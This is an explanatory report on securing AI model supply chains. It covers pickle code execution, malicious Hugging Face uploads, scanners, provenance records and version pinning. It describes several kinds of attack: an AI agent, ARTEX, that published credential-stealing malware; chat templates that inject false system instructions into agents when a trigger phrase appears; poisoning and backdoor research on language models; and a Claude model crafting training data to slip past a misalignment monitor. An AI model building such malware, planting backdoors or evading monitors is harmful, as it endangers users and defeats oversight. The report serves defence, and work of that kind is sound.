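Large quantum computers would break both RSA and the elliptic-curve methods that have replaced it in many products, so cryptographers are developing signatures to withstand them. One candidate for a US standard, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic, 2026). The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK, but a company that had signed its models with it would have had to sign them all again.

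When the invoice company signs its own fine-tuned model, it should therefore use an established method and be able to change it later. RSA keys of 3072 bits or more are a cautious choice, as are standard elliptic-curve keys. To protect against quantum computers, the company can add a second signature with a newer method and require both signatures to be valid, so an attacker would have to break both methods.

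Log entries help verify older models after a signing key is broken. Someone who breaks a developer's key in 2032 can forge a signature that appears to date from 2026, but they can't add an entry to the 2026 part of the log without changing roots that others have already copied. The company can keep accepting the genuine signature if it requires proof that the log entry existed before the key was broken.

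## When a model file is also a program

A valid signature shows the invoice company that it has the files Northfield Models published. But loading those files can still run code on the company's server before the model answers any requests. The code may be in the weights file, in scripts stored beside it, or in the template that formats every prompt.

### How pickle runs code

Pickle is the format built into the programming language Python for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe the process, which for a model goes roughly like this:

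1. An instruction names a Python function, and the interpreter imports it.
2. Other instructions supply the function's arguments, such as the location of some stored numbers.
3. A further instruction calls the function. In a genuine model, it might return a tensor, which is a table of weights.
4. The interpreter adds the result to the object and continues until the whole model is in memory.

The file can specify almost any function that Python can reach, including one that runs commands on the operating system. A malicious file can therefore cause damage in step 3, before the user has a model to inspect. Security researchers have warned of this danger since 2011. Pickle has stayed popular because it can store nearly any Python object and because PyTorch, the main library for building models, uses it.

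### Loading scripts and templates

Weights are useless without code that specifies how to compute with them. Transformers, a library from Hugging Face, includes this code for common model designs. The developer of a new design has to publish Python scripts along with the weights, and the user has to turn on a setting called "trust_remote_code". The library then downloads the scripts and runs them with the user's privileges. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) uses the well-known model DeepSeek-R1 as its example of a model that needs this setting, so a request to turn it on isn't in itself a sign of an attack.

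The chat template is also a small program, written in Jinja. If the server runs it without a sandbox, a malicious template may be able to access Python and run commands. Even in a sandbox, it can add instructions hidden from the user, much like a prompt injection that comes with the model, because templates normally add text to the prompt.

Datasets can carry code in similar ways. In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the intruder used a dataset's loading script and a template in its configuration, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026).

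### What pickle, safetensors and GGUF can carry

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. GGUF followed in August 2023 and is commonly used to run language models on personal computers.

| | Pickle | Safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Almost any Python object | Weights | Weights, settings and usually a chat template |
| Code on loading | Yes, by design | No known way | No known way |
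| Chat template | In a separate file | In a separate file | Inside the model file |
| Extra data after the weights | Not needed, since the file can already hold a program | Loader rejects the file | Loader ignores the data |

The last row comes from *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), a report for the security project Malspark. A GGUF file begins with a table that gives the position of each tensor, and the loader reads only those positions. A program attached to the end of the file has no effect on the model and doesn't run when the model loads, but it is on the user's disk.

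PyTorch has a restricted loader for pickle files called the weights-only unpickler. Its name can give a false sense of security, because it only limits what one file can do while PyTorch loads it. A model repository, the folder that a publisher uploads to a hub, usually also contains a tokenizer, a configuration file, a template and documentation, and sometimes Python scripts. A company that accepts only safetensors weights may still run a script from the same folder.

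### How many models use pickle or custom code

Kellas and colleagues recorded the model formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. At the last point, in March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle model. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle.

Repositories with pickle files had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, but this overstates the exposure. About 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and many users may have loaded that copy instead. The other 400 million or so came from repositories with only pickle files.

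In a January 2026 study, Siddiq and colleagues searched whole hubs for custom code instead. They found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. On two small hubs, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, every repository contained custom code.

These percentages have different denominators. The choice of denominator also affects estimates of how many models use safetensors, so two studies can report quite different figures and both be correct. Only about one in a hundred Hugging Face repositories reaches 1,000 downloads a month, so a share of all repositories mostly describes models that hardly anyone uses. A share of popular repositories is closer to what companies download, but it omits the obscure uploads where an attacker may start. A repository can also contain both pickle and safetensors files, so the shares for the two formats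 can add up to more than 100%.

Custom code is seldom malicious, but some of it is careless. The code checker Semgrep flagged 4.60% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, most often for loading untrusted data unsafely. A loading script can open a pickle file even when the main weights are in safetensors. Another checker, Bandit, flagged 7.70%, but 78% of its individual findings concerned a coding habit that is rarely dangerous.

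### Testing scanners and restricted loaders

A scanner searches a model file for known dangerous functions and warns the user. A restricted loader lets the file call only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has used its restricted loader by default since version 2.6, but the approved list suits models made with PyTorch. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% contained at least one model that needed something outside the list.

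Models for Flair, a library for analysing text, need extra functions, so its developers switched the restriction off in the library's own loading command. One of these models has had over a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marks it as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model and the library's source code to establish that it was harmless, which few users would do.

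The PickleBall loader builds a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It reads the library's source code, works out which functions a genuine model of that type should need, and blocks the rest. If a model refers to a blocked function, PickleBall replaces it with a harmless placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use the placeholder. Building a list takes a median of 14 seconds, and loading becomes about 2% slower.

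They compared four tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models:

| Tool | Type | Malicious models caught or blocked | Harmless models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 75 of 84 | 236 of 252 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that runs the model | 44 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| PyTorch weights-only unpickler | Restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 157 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 84 of 84 | 201 of 252 |

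PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, against 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. All 95 models that PyTorch's loader rejected came from four of the 16 libraries in the test. PickleBall loaded 46 of them but failed to load two models from another library. It did worst with the YOLO image-recognition libraries, where it loaded only 19 of 63 models.

Scanners had already identified 82 of the 84 malicious models on Hugging Face, so the comparison may overstate how well scanners perform in general. The loaders' perfect scores also call for some caution. For most libraries, PickleBall's list allowed calls to 61 functions, although the models in the test called only two. An attacker might be able to combine permitted functions to cause harm; Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but leave the question open.

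### Three malicious uploads of 2026

The security firm HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face on May 7. OpenAI had released the real model in April to detect personal information in text, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the attacker copied the documentation almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords. No check on the weights would have helped, because the harm came from a separate file that users ran themselves. The script also fetched its commands from an outside website, so the attacker could change the attack without changing any hash in the repository.

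The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that matched one of two auto-generated patterns. A company therefore can't use popularity as evidence that a model is genuine. The number of real victims is unknown.

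In November, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious GGUF files, from two accounts. One account had appended a Windows remote-control program to two models. The templates in those models were harmless until November 26, when the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would start the hidden program. The other account's three models had templates aimed at agents. When a certain phrase appeared in a user's message, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script.

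A company that had approved one of the first two models before November 26 and then accepted updates automatically would have received the new template without reviewing it. Pinning the approved version by its hash would have kept out the new template, but the approved file already contained the hidden program.

The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times by November 27 and 2,807 times before their removal two days later, 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* on the Hong Kong news site HK01. Removal didn't delete the copies on users' disks. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, found another copy still available from Ollama's library on November 29. The site recognised it by its hash, without downloading the model.

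JFrog, a software security company, traced the third case to an AI agent in a report of November 24, which ThreatRoundup summarises in *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent, called ARTEX and running on GPT-5.4, published a fake Llama model that collected passwords and keys from any machine that loaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face.

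This model contained malicious code in pickle files, loading scripts and a template. Current PyTorch blocks the pickle files by default, and the sandbox in Transformers blocks the template. The loading scripts still run if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`.

Five hours later the same account published a repository with loading scripts and no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. A scanner that examines weights files had nothing to examine. Siddiq and colleagues had found the same gap when they ran four scanners, including ModelScan, on their collection, and none flagged anything in the scripts that run during loading. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the day the scripts-only repository appeared, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

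### What five in 3.27 million means

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 repositories contain GGUF files, so the five malicious ones are about one in 45,000. Across all 3.27 million repositories the rate is about one in 655,000, but most of those contain no GGUF files. The scan is good evidence that malicious templates and programs attached to GGUF files were rare on Hugging Face on one day in November. It also shows that attackers now use a method that researchers had demonstrated only in the laboratory.

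Düzgün's count covers only GGUF files, so it leaves out malicious pickle files and loading scripts and is not a rate for malicious models in general. Hugging Face had already removed the false Privacy Filter and the AI agent's 13 repositories, so a scan on November 26 could not find them. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a later campaign, most of it on November 29 and 30, with at least 3,501 pages for demonstration apps and 201 model repositories on Hugging Face. The pages sent visitors to malware on another website. Some of the model repositories were empty, so even a scan during the campaign might have counted few of them as malicious.

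The security company Protect AI found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models, according to The Next Web (2026). That is up to 1.3% of models, thousands of times the rate in Düzgün's scan. But a suspicious issue may be just an unusual function in a harmless file, as with the Flair model.

Neither rate measures the invoice company's risk, because companies don't choose models at random. Attackers pick names that people search for, and the two models with the hidden program were advertised as "uncensored" versions of language models. A company that takes a well-known model from its developer's verified account faces a lower risk than one that tries whatever model is trending.

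### Comparing the defences

Several simple rules would have affected the 2026 cases differently:

| Case | Accept weights only as safetensors | Refuse custom loading code | Load without keys or outside connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Privacy Filter | No protection if the user runs the script | No effect, since the user started the script directly | The script can't fetch the malware |
| Program attached to a GGUF file | Excludes the file | No effect | No effect, since the program starts later |
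| Template aimed at agents | Excludes these files, but a separate template can do the same | No effect | No effect, since the template acts during use |
| AI agent's uploads | Excludes the pickle files but not the scripts | Blocks the scripts | The code finds no keys and can't send anything |

Safetensors is the easiest of these defences to rely on, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But it doesn't protect against other files that come with the weights. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned copies of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included an extra pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had published the weights as safetensors. The company should therefore download a fixed list of files instead of the whole repository. If a model exists only as pickle, the company should convert it on an isolated machine, because conversion requires loading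 the pickle once.

Restricted loaders are useful for pickle models that nobody has converted. Their main weakness is that they block legitimate models, which leads users and library developers to turn them off. When a loader blocks a model, the company can choose another one or have an engineer review the blocked function before adding it to the list of allowed functions.

Scanners are a sensible first check because they reject little legitimate work and take few resources to run, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a file is safe. ReversingLabs, a security firm, criticises Picklescan, another scanner that Hugging Face uses, because its list of dangerous functions can't keep up with new threats and because it doesn't properly scan damaged files. A scan can also come too late. A personal web page, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), describes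 a fake model that was downloaded 108 times in three days, while every scanner either showed no issue or had yet to run. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, far too small for a language model, so checking it against the expected size would have exposed it.

Isolated loading limits the damage when the other checks fail. The company can load a new model in a container with no credentials and no outbound connections, like the containers it uses for its agent's tools. A list of permitted websites is weaker than it seems, because the AI agent's code sent stolen data to Hugging Face, which many companies would permit. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. Isolation during loading doesn't stop a template that is triggered by a certain phrase. To guard against this, the company can write or review its own template and have the server use it instead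 of the one in the model file, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) advises.

A company can combine these measures in an approved internal registry, which is its own store of reviewed models. An engineer who wants a new model requests a specific version. A reviewer downloads the permitted files, reads the template and any scripts, loads the model in isolation, and signs the result. Production servers accept models only from the registry. A mirror that automatically copies everything from a public hub offers none of this protection, even if it runs on the company's own network.

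A mistake in one registry review reaches every server that uses the model, and someone may discover a flaw after a model is approved, so the company has to be able to withdraw a model by its hash. If reviews take weeks, staff will download models to their laptops instead. The invoice company has one base model and a few new versions a year, so the work is manageable. A reviewer can read a template in minutes and a loading script in an hour or two, but none of these checks would find a backdoor in the weights.

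## Provenance records for models and training data

Attackers can plant a backdoor in a model's weights by tampering with its training, so the invoice company wants to know what data and process produced its model. Provenance is the record of where an artefact came from and what people and programs did to make it. Northfield Models' signature on the base model shows who released the finished files, but not which documents Northfield trained it on, who supplied them or which code processed them. A developer can sign a model without keeping any record of its training.

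A provenance record has to cover data as well as models. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) defines data provenance as the history of data from its origin through every change to its final state. Model provenance is the history of a model, including its architecture, versions, settings, code and software environment.

### A chain of statements for the invoice model

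A provenance statement is a signed claim about one step in making an artefact. It identifies the step's inputs and outputs by hash and describes the process. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links these statements into a chain by including the hash of each statement in the next one.

Suppose the company exports 40,000 past invoices and the clerks' decisions on them from its accounts system, then fine-tunes the base model on this data. The chain would contain four statements. The hashes are invented and shortened.

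| Statement | Inputs | Process | Output | Earlier statements included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accounts system | Export of invoices and decisions | Raw invoices, 5d08 | None |
| B | Raw invoices, 5d08 | Removal of duplicates and personal details | Cleaned dataset, b31f | Hash of A |
| C | Northfield's training data | Northfield's training | Base model, c4d7 | Whatever Northfield provides |
| D | Cleaned dataset, b31f, and base model, c4d7 | Fine-tuning code and settings | Invoice model, e92a | Hashes of B and C |

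In general, if a process *p* turns inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the statement for that step is

*s* = Sign(H(*x*₁), …, H(*x*ₖ), *p*, H(*y*), H(*s*₁), …, H(*s*ₖ))

where H is a hash function and *s*ᵢ is the statement for the step that produced *x*ᵢ. Suppose someone later edits statement A to hide that a contractor supplied some of the invoices. The hash of A changes and no longer matches the one in B. To conceal the edit, they would have to sign new versions of A, B and D with the original signers' keys, and also remove the old versions from the log.

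In Atlas, the fine-tuning step would work like this:

1. The training service runs a program called an attestation client beside its training software. The client computes the hash of each input and requests a check on it. The check covers the hash, the signature on the input's statement, and the steps before it, as far back as the company's policy requires.
2. Training runs inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. The client records the settings and the changes to the weights.
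3. The client computes the hash of the finished model, adds the hashes of statements B and C, and signs the result with a key generated inside the protected environment.
4. It sends the signed statement to a transparency log, where others can check it.

Statement C is the weak point for most companies. If Northfield publishes nothing about its training, the company can only record that it downloaded a signed model on a certain date. The chain then covers 40,000 invoices in detail but leaves out the far larger collection of text used to train the base model.

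### Recalling a poisoned dataset

In September, the company discovers that a temporary clerk altered some of the decisions in the raw invoices to favour a fraudulent supplier. Each statement links to its inputs, so the company has to follow these links in reverse to find what the altered file affected. It looks for every step that used the file, adds the outputs of those steps to its list, and repeats the search for those outputs until it finds nothing new.

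| Round | Suspect inputs | Steps that used them | New suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw invoices | Cleaning, and sampling for the reporting team | Cleaned dataset, reporting sample |
| 2 | Both datasets | Fine-tuning of invoice model versions 1 and 2, training of a report writer | Three models |
| 3 | Three models | Conversion of version 2 to lower precision | One converted model |
| 4 | Converted model | None | None |

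The company now has the hashes of four models to withdraw from its registry, including a report-writing model that the accounts department may not know about. The search takes seconds with an index of the statements. If there were no statements, somebody would have to ask every team what it had trained on and rely on their memories.

The search finds only what the company recorded. If an engineer copied the raw invoices to a laptop and fine-tuned a model there, no statement links that model to the invoices. If the company learns that one invoice is malicious, a single hash for each dataset won't show which datasets contain it. To find them, it needs a hash for every invoice and a record of how cleaning changed each one, because the cleaned text has a new hash.

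A suspect model may be harmless. The chain shows that the altered decisions were among the inputs to version 1, but not whether they changed its behaviour. Withdrawing all four models is still sensible if the company has earlier versions to go back to.

### What Atlas assumes and what it costs

Spoczynski and colleagues treat training services, model hubs and even the developers of models and datasets as possible attackers. They trust the operators of the transparency log, whoever checks the statements, and the model's users. They also assume the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws and that the organisations involved protect their keys. Their design doesn't cover physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a processor by measuring effects such as timing. The hardware assumption is substantial because researchers have repeatedly found side-channel weaknesses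 in protected environments of this kind.

In preliminary tests, Atlas made training take less than 8% longer, mostly because it had to generate records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. The tests involved fine-tuning BERT, an older language model much smaller than today's, and search-ranking models built on bases with about two billion weights. All three researchers work at Intel, whose processors provide the protected environment in the prototype. The prototype secures the transfer of data to graphics processors, where most large models train, but full coverage depends on newer protected hardware.

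Spoczynski and colleagues argue from the design that Atlas would detect tampering, but they report no attacks on it. The argument is strong for changes made between recorded steps, since these alter a hash. It is weaker for the claim that the records expose developers who leave out or misdescribe an input. Atlas can record only what happens after data enters the pipeline. If the clerk altered the decisions before the export, statement A would still be genuine and accurate, but the file it describes would be poisoned.

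### Who vouches for the record

Several other formats record how an artefact was made. They overlap, and Atlas stores its statements in one of them, but they differ in what they record and whom the reader has to trust.

| Format | What it records | Who vouches for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | The artefact, the system that built it, the build instructions, settings and dependencies | Whoever runs the build system | Where the training data came from before the build |
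| Bill of materials for AI | A list of models, datasets, software, licences and security measures | Its author, who may not have made the system | Whether the list is complete and correct |
| C2PA credential | The hashes of an artefact's files and the "ingredients" that went into it | Whoever signs it | Whether the signer's description is true |

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of specifications for protecting the software production process. *Sentry* (2025) explains that SLSA uses in-toto, a framework in which each party signs a record of what it did and how. A company can also use in-toto to specify who may carry out each step and the order of the steps. SLSA suits fine-tuning quite well, because a training run, like a software build, has inputs, settings and an output. But *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) finds that SLSA covers little of the data's history.

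A bill of materials is a list of components, an idea that software developers took from manufacturing. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents for an AI bill of materials in seven groups: the bill itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For each dataset, the minimum contents include a hash, a licence, the sensitivity of the data, and provenance details such as the source, collection method and cleaning steps.

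The G7 list separates the author of the bill from the producer of the model. A consultant could write a bill for the invoice agent by reading Northfield's website, and the consultant's signature would be valid even if the website was wrong. An author without access to the model's files should mark the model's hash as unknown. The working group acknowledges that a bill of materials is not enough by itself, and that organisations have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

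C2PA credentials began as a way to show where photographs and videos came from. According to C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a fine-tuned model should list its base model and fine-tuning dataset as ingredients, and each saved stage of training can list the stage before it. Datasets usually can't hold a credential inside the file as photographs can, so it goes in a separate file, which people can easily leave behind when they copy the data. One of C2PA's examples labels a hash as the outdated SHA-1, probably by mistake, since the same value is labeled SHA-256 elsewhere in the guidance. Developers should not copy that label.

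A developer can sign a false record, so a record is more convincing if someone else observed the training. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform for this purpose, described in *AIBoMGen*. A user submits data and settings, and the platform trains the model, then produces and signs the bill of materials itself. They report that the platform detected unauthorised changes to every kind of artefact and added negligible time.

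Atlas relies on special hardware to make the observer trustworthy, while AIBoMGen bars users from running their own code on its platform, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype therefore supports only a few approved types of training on tables and images, and couldn't fine-tune the invoice company's language model. Its records also cover only the training step.

Few organisations have much experience with these systems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and provenance for AI. Many proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested it under realistic conditions.

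### Why data is harder to record than code

Some web datasets list addresses instead of storing text or images, so a developer who downloads the pages a year after the list was compiled may receive different contents. If the list includes a hash for each page, the developer can detect and discard changed pages. However, pages change constantly for innocent reasons, such as a new advertisement or a corrected spelling, so strict checking would discard a lot of harmless material. Storing a copy of every page avoids this problem but requires the right to keep the copies. Hashes also give no protection if an attacker altered a page before the list's author computed its hash.

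A hash doesn't show licences or consent either, because it depends only on a file's contents. Two companies may hold identical copies of a dataset when only one has permission to train on it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, which found licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. The invoice company's suppliers sent their invoices to get paid, and may not have agreed to their use in training. The company can add a licence field to its records, but the field's accuracy depends on the person who fills it in.

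Most companies would not publish their invoices to prove what they trained a model on. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends linking the provenance record to the training data with a cryptographic reference that does not expose the data. An auditor with access to the invoices can then hash them and compare the result with the record. Publishing a separate hash for each invoice would reveal more than one hash of the whole set, because anyone with a copy of an invoice could check whether the company had used it.

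If someone asks the company to delete their details, the company can remove the invoice and leave its hash in the log. But an auditor can no longer check that entry, and the model has already learned from the invoice.

### Official guidance and legal duties

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a signed provenance database where users can add entries but not change old ones. It also recommends that the original data be signed and that anyone who revises the data sign the new version. If the invoice company had followed this advice in its accounts system, the clerk's changes would carry the clerk's signature.

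Under the guidance, organisations should also check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and then sign it. For a base model from another developer, they should obtain assurances about its data sources and certification that the training data contained no known compromised data. If a dataset were publicly recalled, this certification would help the company find out whether Northfield had used it. It does little to rule out poisoned data that nobody has discovered. A small customer may also be unable to obtain the certification, since Northfield has no obligation to provide it.

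The agencies' recommendations and the G7 list are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory. Nirujan and colleagues write that organisations with high-risk systems must be able to demonstrate risk management, continuous logging and record-keeping, robustness and human oversight, among other things. Sources differ on what already applies. Vandendriessche and colleagues wrote in January that the Act now requires strict documentation. In June, a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), described the duties that parallel the G7 list as binding "once in effect". A company in the EU therefore has to check when each duty starts and whether its system counts as high-risk. The law firm suggests that a bill of materials could help meet at least some of these duties.

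### Does a known origin make the content safe?

A complete provenance record is evidence that a model is safe only if several other assumptions hold. The sources must have kept harmful material out of everything they supplied, or someone must have found it by inspection. Datasets that seem harmless separately must also be harmless together, and the training process must not add anything harmful. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt each of these assumptions.

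A famous dataset can contain terrible material even if no one has attacked it. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a Stanford investigation that found many images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an open collection of images. A provenance record could have accurately listed LAION-5B as a model's training data without revealing that it contained these images.

An attacker needs little data to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean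 data as the smallest.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the text. Even if Northfield could vouch for 99.99% of a training set that size, the remaining 0.01% could hold about 15,000 documents of the same length, some 60 times the number the attack required. A provenance record with a small gap can therefore miss every document used in an attack.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They tested fairly simple behaviours that are easy to measure, such as gibberish or a switch of language, so a backdoor that makes a model approve certain invoices and act normally otherwise might take a different number of examples. A regular supplier can easily send the company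 hundreds of invoices a year, but the company's clerks determine the correct answer for each one, which makes it harder for the supplier to teach the model a false answer.

Inspection can miss harmful data too. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model produce examples intended to misalign a small research model without alerting an automated monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The researchers had deliberately given it an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, and Anthropic also has other defences. Still, a company that buys a dataset certified as screened should ask whether the seller could have tested the data against the same screen beforehand.

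Checking datasets one at a time can also miss poisoned data whose effect appears or grows when clean data is added. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 poisoned examples linked to answering in German, but the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar clean examples, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the trigger, and never otherwise. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers in the presence of a trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%.

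They explain that the model learns to connect the unusual behaviour with the trigger by contrast with clean examples that lack it. If every example contains the trigger, there is no such contrast. This doesn't contradict the finding that clean training can weaken a backdoor, because the effect depended on how closely the clean data resembled the poisoned data. The experiments used small models and datasets that the researchers had constructed, so they don't show how often this happens by accident. Still, the results mean that an auditor may need to test the combined dataset, because testing the poisoned part alone could find no effect.

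The same experiments also support keeping provenance records. Another model, instructed to answer in German, wrote the 5,000 poisoned examples, but they contained no German. A reviewer could have read every example without finding anything wrong, whereas a record of the model and its instructions would have given the reviewer a reason to be suspicious. The G7 list includes the method used to create synthetic data, and these results suggest that this entry should identify the model by hash.

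### Backdoors that an accurate record would miss

A model can have a backdoor even when its data and training code exactly match the provenance record. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm could hide a backdoor in the program, then sell applicants a service that guarantees approval by changing a few insignificant details of their applications.

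They prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two senses. One construction works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. The other works for particular training methods, and nobody can feasibly detect it even with the complete weights and training data. Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems are too hard for computers to solve.

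The backdoor that full inspection can't detect is the more serious one for provenance. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from, so a statement listing the data and code would be completely accurate. Publishing the random numbers afterwards wouldn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish them from untampered ones.

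The customer can close this route by choosing the random numbers, or by having several independent parties generate them together. Statement D should then record the source of the random numbers as well as the code and settings. The customer also needs proof that the trainer used those numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The remedy works when the customer specifies the whole procedure and only rents computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as Northfield does for the invoice company.

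These proofs concern classifiers and relatively simple training methods, so they don't establish that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also shows that a backdoor planted only through the labels on training examples can't be hidden this well. The training procedure has to learn from those labels which inputs are triggers, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

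The invoice company would need examples of the trigger, and it may have none before the first fraud. Kaneko's result also does not cover backdoors planted through random numbers or direct changes to the weights. A good training record can rule out direct changes and show who chose the random numbers. An attacker would then have to work mainly through the data, where a defender has a better chance of reconstructing the trigger after an incident.

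### Finding the source after an attack

Provenance is most useful once somebody has found a problem. Suppose version 2 of the invoice model approves any invoice with a certain reference number, while version 1 rejects the same invoices. The statements show that both versions used the same base model, code and settings, and that version 2 added 6,000 invoices that two employees had labelled. Investigators can start with those invoices and the two employees instead of the whole company and all its suppliers. Knowing that a signed record exists may also discourage an employee from altering the data, but would have less effect on someone using a stolen account.

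The record narrows the list of suspects much less when the data comes from the public web. It may show that a harmful page came from a site that anyone could edit, in which case most internet users could be responsible. Developers can still remove the page and identify the models that trained on it.

Removing one batch at a time and retraining the model can mislead investigators looking for the responsible data, as the results of Clarke and colleagues show. If a backdoor forms only when poisoned and clean examples occur together, removing the clean batch also removes the backdoor, so a colleague who did nothing wrong can appear responsible. Investigators should therefore read a batch's provenance and test it in different combinations before blaming anyone. The company can act before the investigation ends, because the statements already identify every model that used version 2 or the 6,000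 added invoices.

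## When two models count as the same version

The company can withdraw version 2 of the invoice model only if everyone agrees which files "version 2" refers to. The accounts team may use the name for a folder, while the engineers use it for a smaller copy they made from that folder. An outside provider may change the model it runs without changing the version name.

### Naming a version by its hash

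Cryptographic versioning derives a version's name from its contents. The company hashes the model's complete manifest and uses the result, *v*, as the name:

*v* = H(*path*₁, H(*file*₁), …, *path*ₙ, H(*file*ₙ))

Any change to a file changes the name, so with a strong hash function nobody can put different content behind an old one.

A version number such as 1.3 is a name that a person assigns. Unlike a hash, it shows which release came later, but the publisher can replace the files and keep the number. A label such as "latest" is meant to move from one release to the next. Suppose the company starts 400 copies of the invoice agent one morning using "latest". An engineer moves the label at noon, and another 600 copies start from it that afternoon. Both models appear in the logs as "latest", so an investigator can't tell which one prepared a given payment.

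The company can keep the label and the number for people to use, as long as its servers and logs use the hash. A signed record links each number to its hash. Hugging Face stores models with Git, which computes an identifier for every saved state of a repository. A user who doesn't specify an identifier normally gets the newest state of the main branch, which changes whenever the publisher uploads something.

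### Pinning, rollback and withdrawal

Pinning means configuring a system to accept one exact version. The invoice company's servers would reject any model whose manifest hash differs from the approved one. This blocks fixes as well as unreviewed changes, so somebody has to follow Northfield's announcements and decide when to update the pin.

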